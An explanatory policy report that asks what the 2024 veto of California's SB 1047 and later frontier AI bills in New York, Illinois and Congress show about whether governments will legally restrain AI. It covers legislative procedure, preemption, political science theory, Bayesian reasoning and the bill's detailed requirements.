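# The veto of California's SB 1047 and other defeated frontier AI bills as evidence about whether governments will restrain AI

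## The question and the bills in brief

Since 2024, legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the US Congress have written bills to limit how companies develop and release the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Some became law and others failed. People who disagree about how societies will handle AI now cite those outcomes as evidence about whether a government would stop a developer from releasing an AI system that nobody could show to be safe.

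The claim under test is that governments would restrain a dangerous AI system even if its developer objected. Restraint here means legally binding limits on developing or releasing AI. A company that withholds its own model, or promises to test it first, may make the public safer, but these voluntary steps are not government restraint.

Nobody can yet observe whether governments will restrain AI, so people look to similar past decisions. Bills on advanced AI are an obvious source because elected officials had to vote on, sign or reject proposals to constrain AI companies, and often explained their decisions publicly.

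The argument began on September 29, 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take steps to prevent catastrophic harm. Brice (2024) reported in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that the bill would have set a de facto national standard, since no federal law on AI safety existed. Scott Wiener, the California state senator who sponsored the bill, said in response to the veto that AI companies now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers".

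Later events offer evidence for both answers. In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed an AI safety law and complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass a similar one because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to Capitol News Illinois. In September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that AI companies could regulate themselves and ruled out a halt to AI development, as Roll Call reported in *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Two months later Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, issued recommendations that would let California order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). That same month Rubenstein argued in *The Myth of Inevitability* (2026)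 that unless Congress acts, US states have a political opening, and perhaps a moral duty, to protect their citizens.

### What a frontier model is

An AI model is a computer program that gets its abilities from training. The developer feeds it very large amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs improve. A frontier model is one of the most capable general models of its time. "General" means that people can use the same model for many tasks, such as writing, programming and analysing documents, unlike a system built only to read X-rays. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) describes frontier models as the most advanced and most expensive ones.

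That description is too loose for a statute, because a company has to know whether the law applies to it. Lawmakers therefore usually define frontier models by the resources used to train them. The most common measure is a compute threshold, the number of training operations above which a law applies. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. The first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) at a computing cost of more than $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopted California's definition of the models covered.

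SB 1047 also used a measure of spending, a figure of $100 million in training costs, as Brice noted. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, bases coverage on the developer as well as the model. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that it ties coverage to large investments in AI research and development, and so reaches only a handful of companies (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Computation and spending are both stand-ins for capability, and neither measures danger directly.

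### Four degrees of restraint

The bills differ greatly in how far they would let a government go. Four degrees, from the weakest to the strongest, cover the range:

- Disclosure: developers must publish safety information or report it to officials, but they still decide what to release. Under the RAISE Act, for example, developers must publish risk management documents and report safety incidents, as the law firm Davis Polk explains.
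- A legal duty to prevent harm: developers must take precautions, and they face penalties or lawsuits if they fail. SB 1047 would have let California's attorney general hold developers liable for harm from models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*.
- A public power to block or withdraw a model: an official can forbid a release or order a developer to shut a model down. A congressional bill of July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).
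- A ban: the law forbids a whole kind of AI development or release, whatever precautions the developer takes. An example would be a prohibition on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

A duty and a power to block differ in who decides whether a developer's precautions are good enough. Under a duty, the developer decides, though a court may later disagree. With a power to block, an official can overrule the developer before the model is released or once it is in use.

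A single bill can combine several degrees. The July bill on emergency shutdowns, the AI Kill Switch Act, would also require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Senate negotiators chose a similar mixture in a draft that became public in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the draft as pairing a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions, with a federal power to block unsafe models.

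Some proposals fall near the line between disclosure and restraint. An audit requirement goes further than asking a developer to describe its work, because outsiders check that work. But an audit alone gives no official the power to hold a model back, so it belongs with disclosure. California's November 2026 recommendations include a power to "cap" recursive self-improvement. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, called this a ban in comments published in Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). Whether it would work as one depends on how officials used it.

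### How a bill becomes law

California's legislature has two houses, an Assembly of 80 members and a Senate of 40. A member introduces a bill in one house, where committees examine it and can amend or block it. If they approve it, the full house votes. An ordinary bill needs a majority of all members, 41 in the Assembly or 21 in the Senate, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. The other house then repeats these steps. If it changes the text, the first house must vote again on the changes. SB 1047 began in the Senate and the Assembly amended it, so senators voted on it twice.

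The bill then goes to the governor, who can sign it, veto it or let it become law without a signature. In election years most of the important bills arrive at the end of August, and the governor has until September 30 to act on them. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 one day before that deadline. The legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate), but the Los Angeles Times called this a major hurdle and said an override would be unusual.

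New York follows the same basic path, but by custom a governor who likes only part of a bill can sign it on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes, called chapter amendments. Governor Kathy Hochul insisted on such changes before approving the RAISE Act (Berman and Oberfield, 2025), so the act has two signing dates, three months apart.

In Congress, a bill normally starts in a committee of the House of Representatives or the Senate. The committee may hold hearings and then a "markup", a meeting at which members amend the bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never reach a markup. The leaders of each chamber largely control which of the remaining bills get a floor vote. A simple majority is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills in the Senate first need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. Certain budget bills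 are exempt and can pass the Senate with a simple majority. Both chambers must approve the same text before it goes to the president. If the president vetoes it, Congress can override the veto only with a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

Sponsors often publish a draft or an outline before they introduce a bill, to collect comments and supporters. Several of the federal proposals of 2026 were at this early stage, and journalists do not always distinguish them from introduced bills. An introduced bill lapses if it has not become law by the end of the two-year Congress, and its sponsors then have to reintroduce it. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

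### Preemption

The US Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over US state law, so federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts, and courts can also find that a state law is preempted because it conflicts with a federal one. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it can direct federal lawyers to challenge that law in court.

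The effect of preemption depends on what Congress puts in place of the laws it overrides. A federal law can set a floor, which is a minimum that US states may exceed, or a ceiling, which stops them from requiring more. The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the House outlined in November 2026, would be a floor that leaves US states free to adopt stronger protections, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Congress could also override US state laws and put nothing in their place. Here, "moratorium" means a federal bar on making or enforcing US state AI laws for a fixed time, not a pause in AI development.

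The scope of preemption in the FRONTIER Act changed during drafting. Its sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, began with a draft that would have preempted US state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The version they introduced in July overrides state law only on the catastrophic risks the bill addresses, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. States would keep their authority over matters such as child safety, privacy and consumer protection, but could not set their own rules on reporting catastrophic risk. In September, however, Roll Call described the bill as overriding state laws on AI development for three years.

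### Timeline, February 2024 to December 2026

- February 7, 2024: Wiener introduced SB 1047, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.
- May 21, 2024: The California Senate passed SB 1047, as the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) recorded.
- August 28 and 29, 2024: The Assembly passed an amended SB 1047, and the Senate accepted the changes.
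- September 29, 2024: Newsom vetoed SB 1047.
- May 22, 2025: The US House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on US state AI laws.
- June 12, 2025: Both houses of New York's legislature had now passed the RAISE Act.
- July 1, 2025: The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill.
- September 29, 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a transparency law and the first law in a US state on frontier developers, which the encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists by its full name.
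- December 19, 2025: Hochul signed the RAISE Act, a week after President Donald Trump signed an order against US state AI laws, as Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).
- March 27, 2026: Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.
- June 4, 2026: Roll Call reported on the Obernolte–Trahan draft.
- July 6, 2026: Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, which adds yearly independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.
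- July 23, 2026: Members of the US House introduced the FRONTIER Act and, separately, the AI Kill Switch Act.
- September 14, 2026: Stan described the Senate draft, which would also override US state AI laws.
- September 15, 2026: Roll Call found that no AI safety bill in Congress seemed to have enough support to advance.
- September 18, 2026: Newsom ordered California agencies to draft new AI safety rules, reviving parts of SB 1047, as Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*.
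- November 18, 2026: Newsom released the recommendations on safety standards, emergency shutdowns and recursive self-improvement.
- November 19, 2026: Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published their outline of the SAFE AI Act.
- Early December 2026: None of these federal proposals had become law, and California's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, had promised to move quickly on legislation in January.

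## What a defeated bill can show: theory and rival readings

People who cite the veto of SB 1047 as proof that governments will not restrain AI often give the argument in one sentence. In full, it needs six premises:

1. SB 1047 and later bills like it gave governments a fair chance to restrain AI at a tolerable cost.
2. Governments turned that chance down.
3. They did so because they would not accept the costs of limiting AI, and not because of flaws in the bills or the choice of one official.
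4. Their attitude will stay much the same as AI systems become more capable and the danger becomes easier to see.
5. A government that refuses a general rule about AI will also refuse to stop a particular dangerous system.
6. What holds for California and Congress holds for governments elsewhere.

Newsom vetoed the bill after both houses of California's legislature had approved it, so even the claim that "governments" turned it down is open to question. The argument also needs all six premises to be true. A reader who gave each one an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give all six together only about a 26% chance (0.8 to the sixth power). The conclusion could still be true for other reasons, such as competition between countries, but then the veto would not be the evidence for it.

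Most of the published disagreement is about why the bill failed. Commentators have given three main explanations, and they lead to different expectations about later bills.

### Three readings of the defeat

On the unwillingness reading, the bills failed because governments will not accept the sacrifices that limiting AI requires. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, come close to this view. In *Won’t the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), published on the website for their book, they wrote that governments had "yet to muster anything approaching a serious response". They say policymakers assume that engineers will solve the safety problem, while people in the AI industry assume that regulation will. However, they do not mention SB 1047, and part of their complaint is that officials misunderstand the danger. This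 is more hopeful than if officials understood the danger and still refused the sacrifices, because governments may act once they see it.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who concluded from the veto that Newsom would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too. But she blamed lobbyists, so her conclusion is more about how easily one governor gives in to pressure than about governments in general.

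Unwillingness could also grow over time. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that the most visible losses from restraint will grow as the economy, the military and daily life come to depend on AI. The paper also says this might not happen, because job losses or misuse could turn the public against AI, and a rule that let people keep using existing systems would take less away from them. If the unwillingness reading is right, later bills should fail or lose their burdensome parts, no matter who is governor or how well the sponsors draft them.

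The blockage reading is that most lawmakers were willing and a few veto points stopped them. A veto point is any person or body whose refusal alone can stop a bill. The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported SB 1047, put it this way in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*: "one specific governor vetoed one specific bill". He expected supporters to win within a few years. He thought the bill failed because its wealthy opponents had spent decades building political influence, while the AI safety movement was new. In Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Shakeel Hashim similarly attributed the veto to Democratic donors and Newsom's presidential ambitions. Garrison Lovely's main point in Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) was that AI companies did not want to be liable for harm caused by their models.

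This reading has two weaknesses. First, it treats a legislator's vote as a sign of willingness, but a legislator who expects a veto can vote yes without facing the law's consequences. Second, if industry donors can influence whoever holds the veto, the obstacle is permanent, and the result is the same as if legislators were unwilling. Alexander's optimism depends on the obstacle being temporary. Mowshowitz was less sure, but listed several things that might change Newsom's mind, including AI incidents, a much more capable model and second thoughts among Newsom's advisers. He also mentioned speculation that powerful people did not want to give Wiener a victory, in which case the veto would be almost no evidence of attitudes toward AI.

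On the bill-quality reading, the bills failed because they were poorly designed or premature, so their failure is weak evidence about how better bills would fare. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that the bill was "biting off more than it could chew". It combined liability, customer checks for data centers, an auditing system with its own regulator, whistleblower protections and a public computing project. He suggested splitting it up, and expected serious work on audits, whistleblowers or transparency to produce something sensible. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, were more sympathetic to the bill. They thought it attracted hostility partly because the first version contained perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that could have affected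 openly released models, and they advised sponsors to tailor later bills accordingly.

Other critics objected to the whole approach. In *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared it to penalizing carmakers for accidents involving their vehicles. The AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote in his newsletter piece *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* that the bill "would have hurt innovation without making anyone safer". Sponsors can answer Ball's objection that a bill contains too much by cutting it, but no redrafting will satisfy critics who think it is a mistake to regulate models at all.

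Alexander replied to Ball that supporters had already weakened SB 1047 considerably and that large technology companies had ignored the concessions. He therefore wanted Ball to show that some group of opponents would accept a slightly weaker bill.

The readings overlap, and a person can hold more than one. They lead to different expectations in these situations:

| Reading | A similar bill reaches a new governor | A narrower bill reaches the same governor | A serious AI accident happens |
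|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness | It fails or loses its costly parts | It passes only if it costs developers little | Attention rises, but binding limits do not follow |
| Blockage | It can pass if the new governor depends less on its opponents | It passes if the opponents relax | A veto becomes politically costly, so a strong bill can pass |
| Bill-quality | It fails again unless the sponsors fix it | It passes | A well-drafted bill passes more easily |

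California came close to running the test in the middle column. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after the veto, was "much narrower than its predecessor", according to an Assembly committee's *SB 53 APCP Analysis* (2025), and the Senate had passed it 37 to 0. Ball could say this supports his advice, and Alexander could point out that he had predicted a victory. But SB 53 is mainly a transparency law, so its passage fits equally well with the view that governments will accept only undemanding measures. A carefully drafted bill with a legal duty to prevent harm, or a power to block models, would be a better test.

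### What theories of lawmaking predict

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, Tsebelis (1995) defined a "veto player" as an individual or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Presidents and legislative chambers are "institutional" veto players because the constitution gives them that role. California has three for an ordinary bill: the Assembly, the Senate and the governor. In *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their views move further apart.

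Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0 stands for no law on frontier AI and 10 for a ban, and that each veto player prefers whichever option is closer to its own ideal. Suppose also that the Assembly's ideal is 6, the Senate's is 5 and the governor's is 2. The governor will accept any bill between 0 and 4, because every bill in that range is closer to 2 than no law is. A bill at 5 therefore fails and a bill at 3 passes, although all three players want some law and none has changed its mind.

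All three readings could describe that result, because the governor will not go beyond 4, the governor alone blocks the stronger bill, and a more modest bill succeeds. The defeat shows an upper limit on what the least willing player would accept at the time, but not why the limit is there or how easily it could move. Tsebelis's theory takes the players' preferences as given, while the dispute about AI is largely about those preferences.

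In *Pivotal Politics*, Keith Krehbiel argues that the decisive member of Congress is usually the one whose support would end a filibuster (the use of extended debate to prevent a vote) or override a presidential veto, rather than the one who gives a bill a simple majority. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare present his model as a sequence. The legislator in the middle of the range of opinion proposes a bill or accepts the status quo. Then the member whose vote completes a three-fifths majority decides whether to end debate. Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill, and Congress may override a veto.

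For a frontier AI bill in the US Senate, this means ranking the 100 senators from most to least favorable and looking at the 60th. If that senator prefers the status quo, the bill fails even with 59 supporters. In California, the deciding members after a veto are the 27th senator and the 54th Assembly member in similar rankings of each chamber, because their votes would complete an override. Krehbiel concluded that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the presidency, and that the bills that do pass usually have support from both parties. The failure of a federal AI bill is therefore weaker evidence of unwillingness to restrain AI than it looks, since most bills would fail anyway.

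Neither theory explains where the opposition comes from. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) gives part of the answer. If a law would benefit millions of people, each of them gains whether or not they campaign for it, so most leave the work to others. Ostrom's *Collective Action and the Evolution of Social Norms* quotes Olson's conclusion that "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests", with exceptions for small groups and for groups that can use coercion or another special device. A few companies facing a large cost can organize much more easily. For frontier AI, this predicts that developers will lobby hard while the public, whose potential benefit is larger in total but spread thinly, will mostly stay out of it.

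James Q. Wilson refined this by looking at costs and benefits separately. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, summarizes his four types:

- Majoritarian politics: many people pay and many people benefit.
- Interest group politics: one small group pays and another benefits.
- Client politics: many people pay and a small group benefits.
- Entrepreneurial politics: a small group pays and many people benefit.

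SB 1047 looks like entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of developers would pay for protection that everyone would share. Such bills need an "entrepreneur", usually a politician or campaigner, who can make an inattentive public care. Wiener tried to play that role. But DeLong also mentions an objection from another reviewer, Peter Schuck, that often nobody knows in advance who will bear the costs and who will benefit, and this was true of SB 1047. Kohler and Klaus describe how opponents warned that the bill would devastate the openly shared software on which small developers rely. If many small developers believed that they would pay, opposition to the bill was no longer concentrated among a few companies.

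Bills of this kind do sometimes pass. Melnick argued in *Strange Bedfellows Make Normal Politics* that Olson's theory was seriously incomplete, because American environmental groups survived and forced companies to spend enormous sums on pollution control. The groups copied the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader, who labeled legislators' votes as for or against consumers, which challengers could then use against them in elections. Even so, Melnick wrote, failure is much more common than success. Nearly every Congress of the 1980s considered amendments to the Clean Air Act, but none became law until 1990. Anyone who concluded from those failures in 1989 that Congress would never strengthen the act would have been proved wrong a year later.

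Pepper Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue in *Billionaire Backlash* that a corporate scandal can turn vague public opinion into outrage, making it embarrassing for legislators to side with lobbyists. But even the 2008 financial crisis was not enough by itself to produce strong financial regulation in their account, according to Prospect's review of the book. The record is mixed, especially in the United States, according to the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*. This suggests that a dangerous AI incident would improve a bill's chances without guaranteeing its success.

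The same theories also call for caution about bills that pass. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article on AI legislation, cites the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that regulation tends to arise when a concentrated group benefits and the public is unlikely to notice the cost. Large technology companies are well placed to obtain laws that suit them. A new AI law may therefore reflect what developers wanted, and only its content can show whether it restrains them.

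All of this concerns bills that legislators considered. In the 1960s the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power also works earlier, through "nondecision-making", when influential people keep a threatening issue from coming up for decision. If they are right, the strongest AI proposals will rarely become bills, and sponsors will drop the most threatening provisions before anyone votes. The public record would then make governments look more willing to restrain AI than they are. The idea is hard to test, because a proposal nobody introduced leaves few traces. Debnam, in *Nondecisions and Power*, objected that the concept had not become a useful analytic tool, and that the ordinary study of decisions could already serve the same purpose. Researchers can at least look for early drafts, deleted clauses and sponsors who say why they asked for less.

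### How far one veto should move a belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can measure how much a single veto shows. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone starts out 50% confident that the government is unwilling to restrain AI. They think an unwilling government would have a 90% chance of vetoing a bill like SB 1047, and a willing one would have a 60% chance of vetoing it because of bad drafting or pressure on the governor.

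Imagine 100 such situations. In 50 of them the government is unwilling, and 45 of those end in a veto. In the other 50 the government is willing, and 30 of those end in a veto. That makes 75 vetoes, of which 45 come from unwilling governments:

P(unwilling, given a veto) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

The veto moves the person from 50% to 60%, a modest change. The result depends mostly on the assumed 0.6 probability that a willing government would veto such a bill. Someone who puts that probability at only 0.3 ends up at 75%, while someone who thinks any governor would have vetoed the bill, willing or not, stays at 50%.

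The more people expected the veto, the less it should also have changed their minds. Alexander reports that the day before the veto, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, gave the bill a 33% chance of becoming law, and so a 67% chance of failing. Someone who agreed with the markets and was 50% confident that the government was unwilling to restrain AI could not reasonably have become more than about 75% confident (0.5 divided by 0.67) after the veto, even if they were certain that an unwilling government would veto the bill.

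Now suppose that the same governor later reverses course and supports a strong law, one that lets officials shut down a dangerous model. Our imaginary person thinks that this had a probability of 0.2 if the government was unwilling and 0.5 if it was willing, taking the earlier veto into account. Starting from 60%, the calculation is:

(0.6 × 0.2) / (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 37.5%

The reversal more than cancels the effect of the veto. A reversal that is politically easier has less effect. If the governor signs only a disclosure law, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the estimate falls from 60% to about 53%. Newsom's signing of SB 53 was closer to this easier kind. His November 2026 recommendations on emergency shutdowns were closer to the harder kind, although they are not binding.

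### Which cases people count

The cases are few and related. If five bills failed independently, each with the same probabilities as the veto in the example, the estimate would rise from 50% to about 88%. But if a single obstacle, such as one reluctant leader, defeated all five, they would be little more evidence than one case, and the estimate should stay near 60%.

People also remember some bills better than others. Ball pointed out that Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills from the same legislative session. Most of these dealt with narrower matters such as deepfakes, so they are poor evidence about catastrophic risk, but a person who heard only about SB 1047 would have underestimated California's willingness to regulate AI at all. A list of famous defeats can also overstate support for regulation, because it contains unusually popular bills and leaves out those that hardly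 any legislator would support. SB 1047 became famous partly because it came so close to becoming law, while a bill that dies in its first committee gets no national debate.

Sponsors also weaken bills in advance to improve their chances. Rejecting a softened bill is therefore stronger evidence that a government is unwilling to restrain AI than rejecting a demanding one, while accepting a softened bill is weaker evidence that it is willing. Anyone who compares bills by title alone, or counts wins and losses, will miss this.

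The largest gap in the argument is that a government that refuses a general rule might still stop one plainly dangerous system. A general rule immediately imposes costs on every company it covers, to prevent a harm that may never happen. Stopping a system that has already behaved dangerously affects one developer, and the public can see the benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares describe Google's chief executive as making a similar hopeful argument, that humanity becomes more likely to rally against the risk as it grows. They reject it because decision-makers often fail to react appropriately until after a disaster.

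Whether a government restrains AI depends largely on whether the danger becomes clear in time. Newsom wrote in his veto message that California's approach must be based on evidence, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists him among a diverse group of people who demand this. The paper argues that postponing rules on transparency and accountability for lack of evidence is counterproductive. Such rules are one way for officials to learn what a company's systems can do. Without them, a government willing to stop a dangerous model might not find out about it until after its release.

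A government that wanted to restrain AI would also need the legal authority to act. Kohler and Klaus note that ordinary negligence law already requires developers to take reasonable care, but courts mostly enforce this duty through lawsuits after someone is harmed. SB 1047 would have let California seek court orders against companies that refused to test their most advanced models. An official who opposed the bill in 2024 might later want to stop a particular system and find that no law lets the state do so quickly enough.

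## What SB 1047 would have required

How much the veto reveals depends on how much the bill would have required of developers. People disagreed about that at the time. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) mentions descriptions ranging from "light-touch" to "authoritarian". Legislators also amended the bill repeatedly between February and August 2024, so a claim that was roughly true of one version could be false of the next. Newsom vetoed the version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* that both houses had approved at the end of August.

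### Covered models and critical harms

The bill's duties would have applied to "covered models". Until the end of 2026, a model would have counted if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computation cost more than $100 million. Developers would have estimated the cost themselves, using average cloud prices at the start of training. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure, apart from adjustments for inflation.

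These thresholds were high for 2024. In its June analysis of the bill, the Assembly's privacy committee estimated that the most advanced models had used about a tenth of the computation the bill specified. If that was right, the bill would have covered no model then on the market.

A separate rule dealt with fine-tuning, which means training an existing model on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would become the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who spent less would have no duties as a developer.

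The bill aimed to prevent four kinds of "critical harm":

- Mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them.
- Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model that acts with little human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it.
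- Other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The model also had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. The harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have found the same dangerous information elsewhere. The bill left "mass casualties" undefined, and the fourth category is open-ended, so courts would have had to settle some of the boundaries.

### A $150 million training run

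Suppose a company plans to train a model in 2026 with 2 × 10^26 operations and spend $150 million on computing. The model would exceed both thresholds, so the company would have duties before training starts.

SB 1047 would have required each company it covered to protect its model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. The company would also have needed to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. It would have had to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework, explaining how it would test for critical harm, how those tests allowed for later modifications to the model, and when it would shut the model down. The protocol had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The company would have published the protocol,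 with redactions for trade secrets and public safety, and sent a copy to California's attorney general, who could have asked for the full text.

After training a model, the company would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place.

A company whose tests showed that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon could still have released the model if the safeguards worked well enough. But if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the company could not have released the model or used it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. This rule covered internal use too, so the company could not have kept a dangerous model from the public while using it to write commercial software.

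If the company goes ahead, it has continuing duties:

- Within 30 days of first using or releasing the model, and every year afterwards, a senior executive signs a statement of compliance for the attorney general. It describes the critical harms that the model might cause and the risk that the protocol will not prevent them.
- An outside auditor checks the company's compliance every year, and the company publishes a redacted report.
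- The company reports safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Examples are the theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or a failure of important controls, if the event demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm.
- The company may not stop or punish employees who warn the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about violations or an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This protection extends to contractors and unpaid advisers who work on such risks, and it applies even if no one has broken the law.

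If the company rents a cluster of machines with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, the provider must record who the customer is, how it pays and what it wants the computing power for. The provider must also be able to shut down the machines the customer is using. A cluster at that threshold could complete this training run in about 23 days at full speed.

A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the rules. The governor would have appointed five members, including experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety, and legislative leaders the other four. The Government Operations Agency would have needed the board's approval for its compute thresholds, its binding rules for auditors and its guidance on preventing critical harm. Developers would have had to consider the guidance, but it would not have been binding. Neither the board nor the agency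 would have had the power to approve or reject a model.

The attorney general would have enforced the bill in court. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or $15 million in this case. For a later violation it would have been 30%, or $45 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. If the company failed to publish its protocol but caused no such harm or threat, the attorney general could have asked a judge to order it to comply, but could not have collected the $15 million.

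The penalty would also be small compared with the damage from a catastrophe, since $15 million is 3% of the $500 million damage threshold. But the attorney general could seek monetary and punitive damages too, which the bill did not cap. Those would matter much more than the penalty to a company worried about causing a disaster.

### How the bill changed between February and August

Wiener's original version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a capability that could enable critical harm. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the precautions. Otherwise, it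 had to write a protocol giving "reasonable assurance" of safety and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

To claim the exemption, developers would have had to judge a model before it existed. The California Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22, because a company would need to train the model to find out whether it could skip the precautions. The Assembly's privacy committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and removed it in June, so that every developer of a covered model would have the same basic duties.

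Some of the June amendments made the bill stricter. The earlier text told developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The committee worried that this wording might only require developers to try not to release such a model, so it substituted a clear prohibition. It also added a requirement that, from 2028, developers obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited auditor before releasing a model, which would have let private auditors hold up a release. The final bill kept yearly audits but dropped the certificate.

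The best-known changes to SB 1047 came in August. On July 23, Anthropic (2024), a San Francisco company that would have had to comply with the bill, had written to the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It wanted a "deterrence" approach, in which companies would write and publish their own protocols and the government's main role would be to hold them responsible if a catastrophe occurred. It argued that AI safety was too new a field for officials to know which precautions worked, and that premature rules could lock in bad practices.

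The committee approved a heavily amended bill in mid-August. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups sponsoring the bill, listed the changes in a table titled *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. It compares the first and last versions of the bill with what Anthropic wanted.

| Provision | As introduced | As passed | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
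| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a new board | Abolish the division (met) |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the protocol would prevent critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent it | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging reasonable care (met) |
| False statements | Developers certified their safety determinations under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause | Remove perjury (met) |
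| Civil penalties | Available without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Limit enforcement before harm to a few cases (partly met) |
| Customer checks by compute providers | Yes | Yes | Remove them (not met) |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days (not met) |

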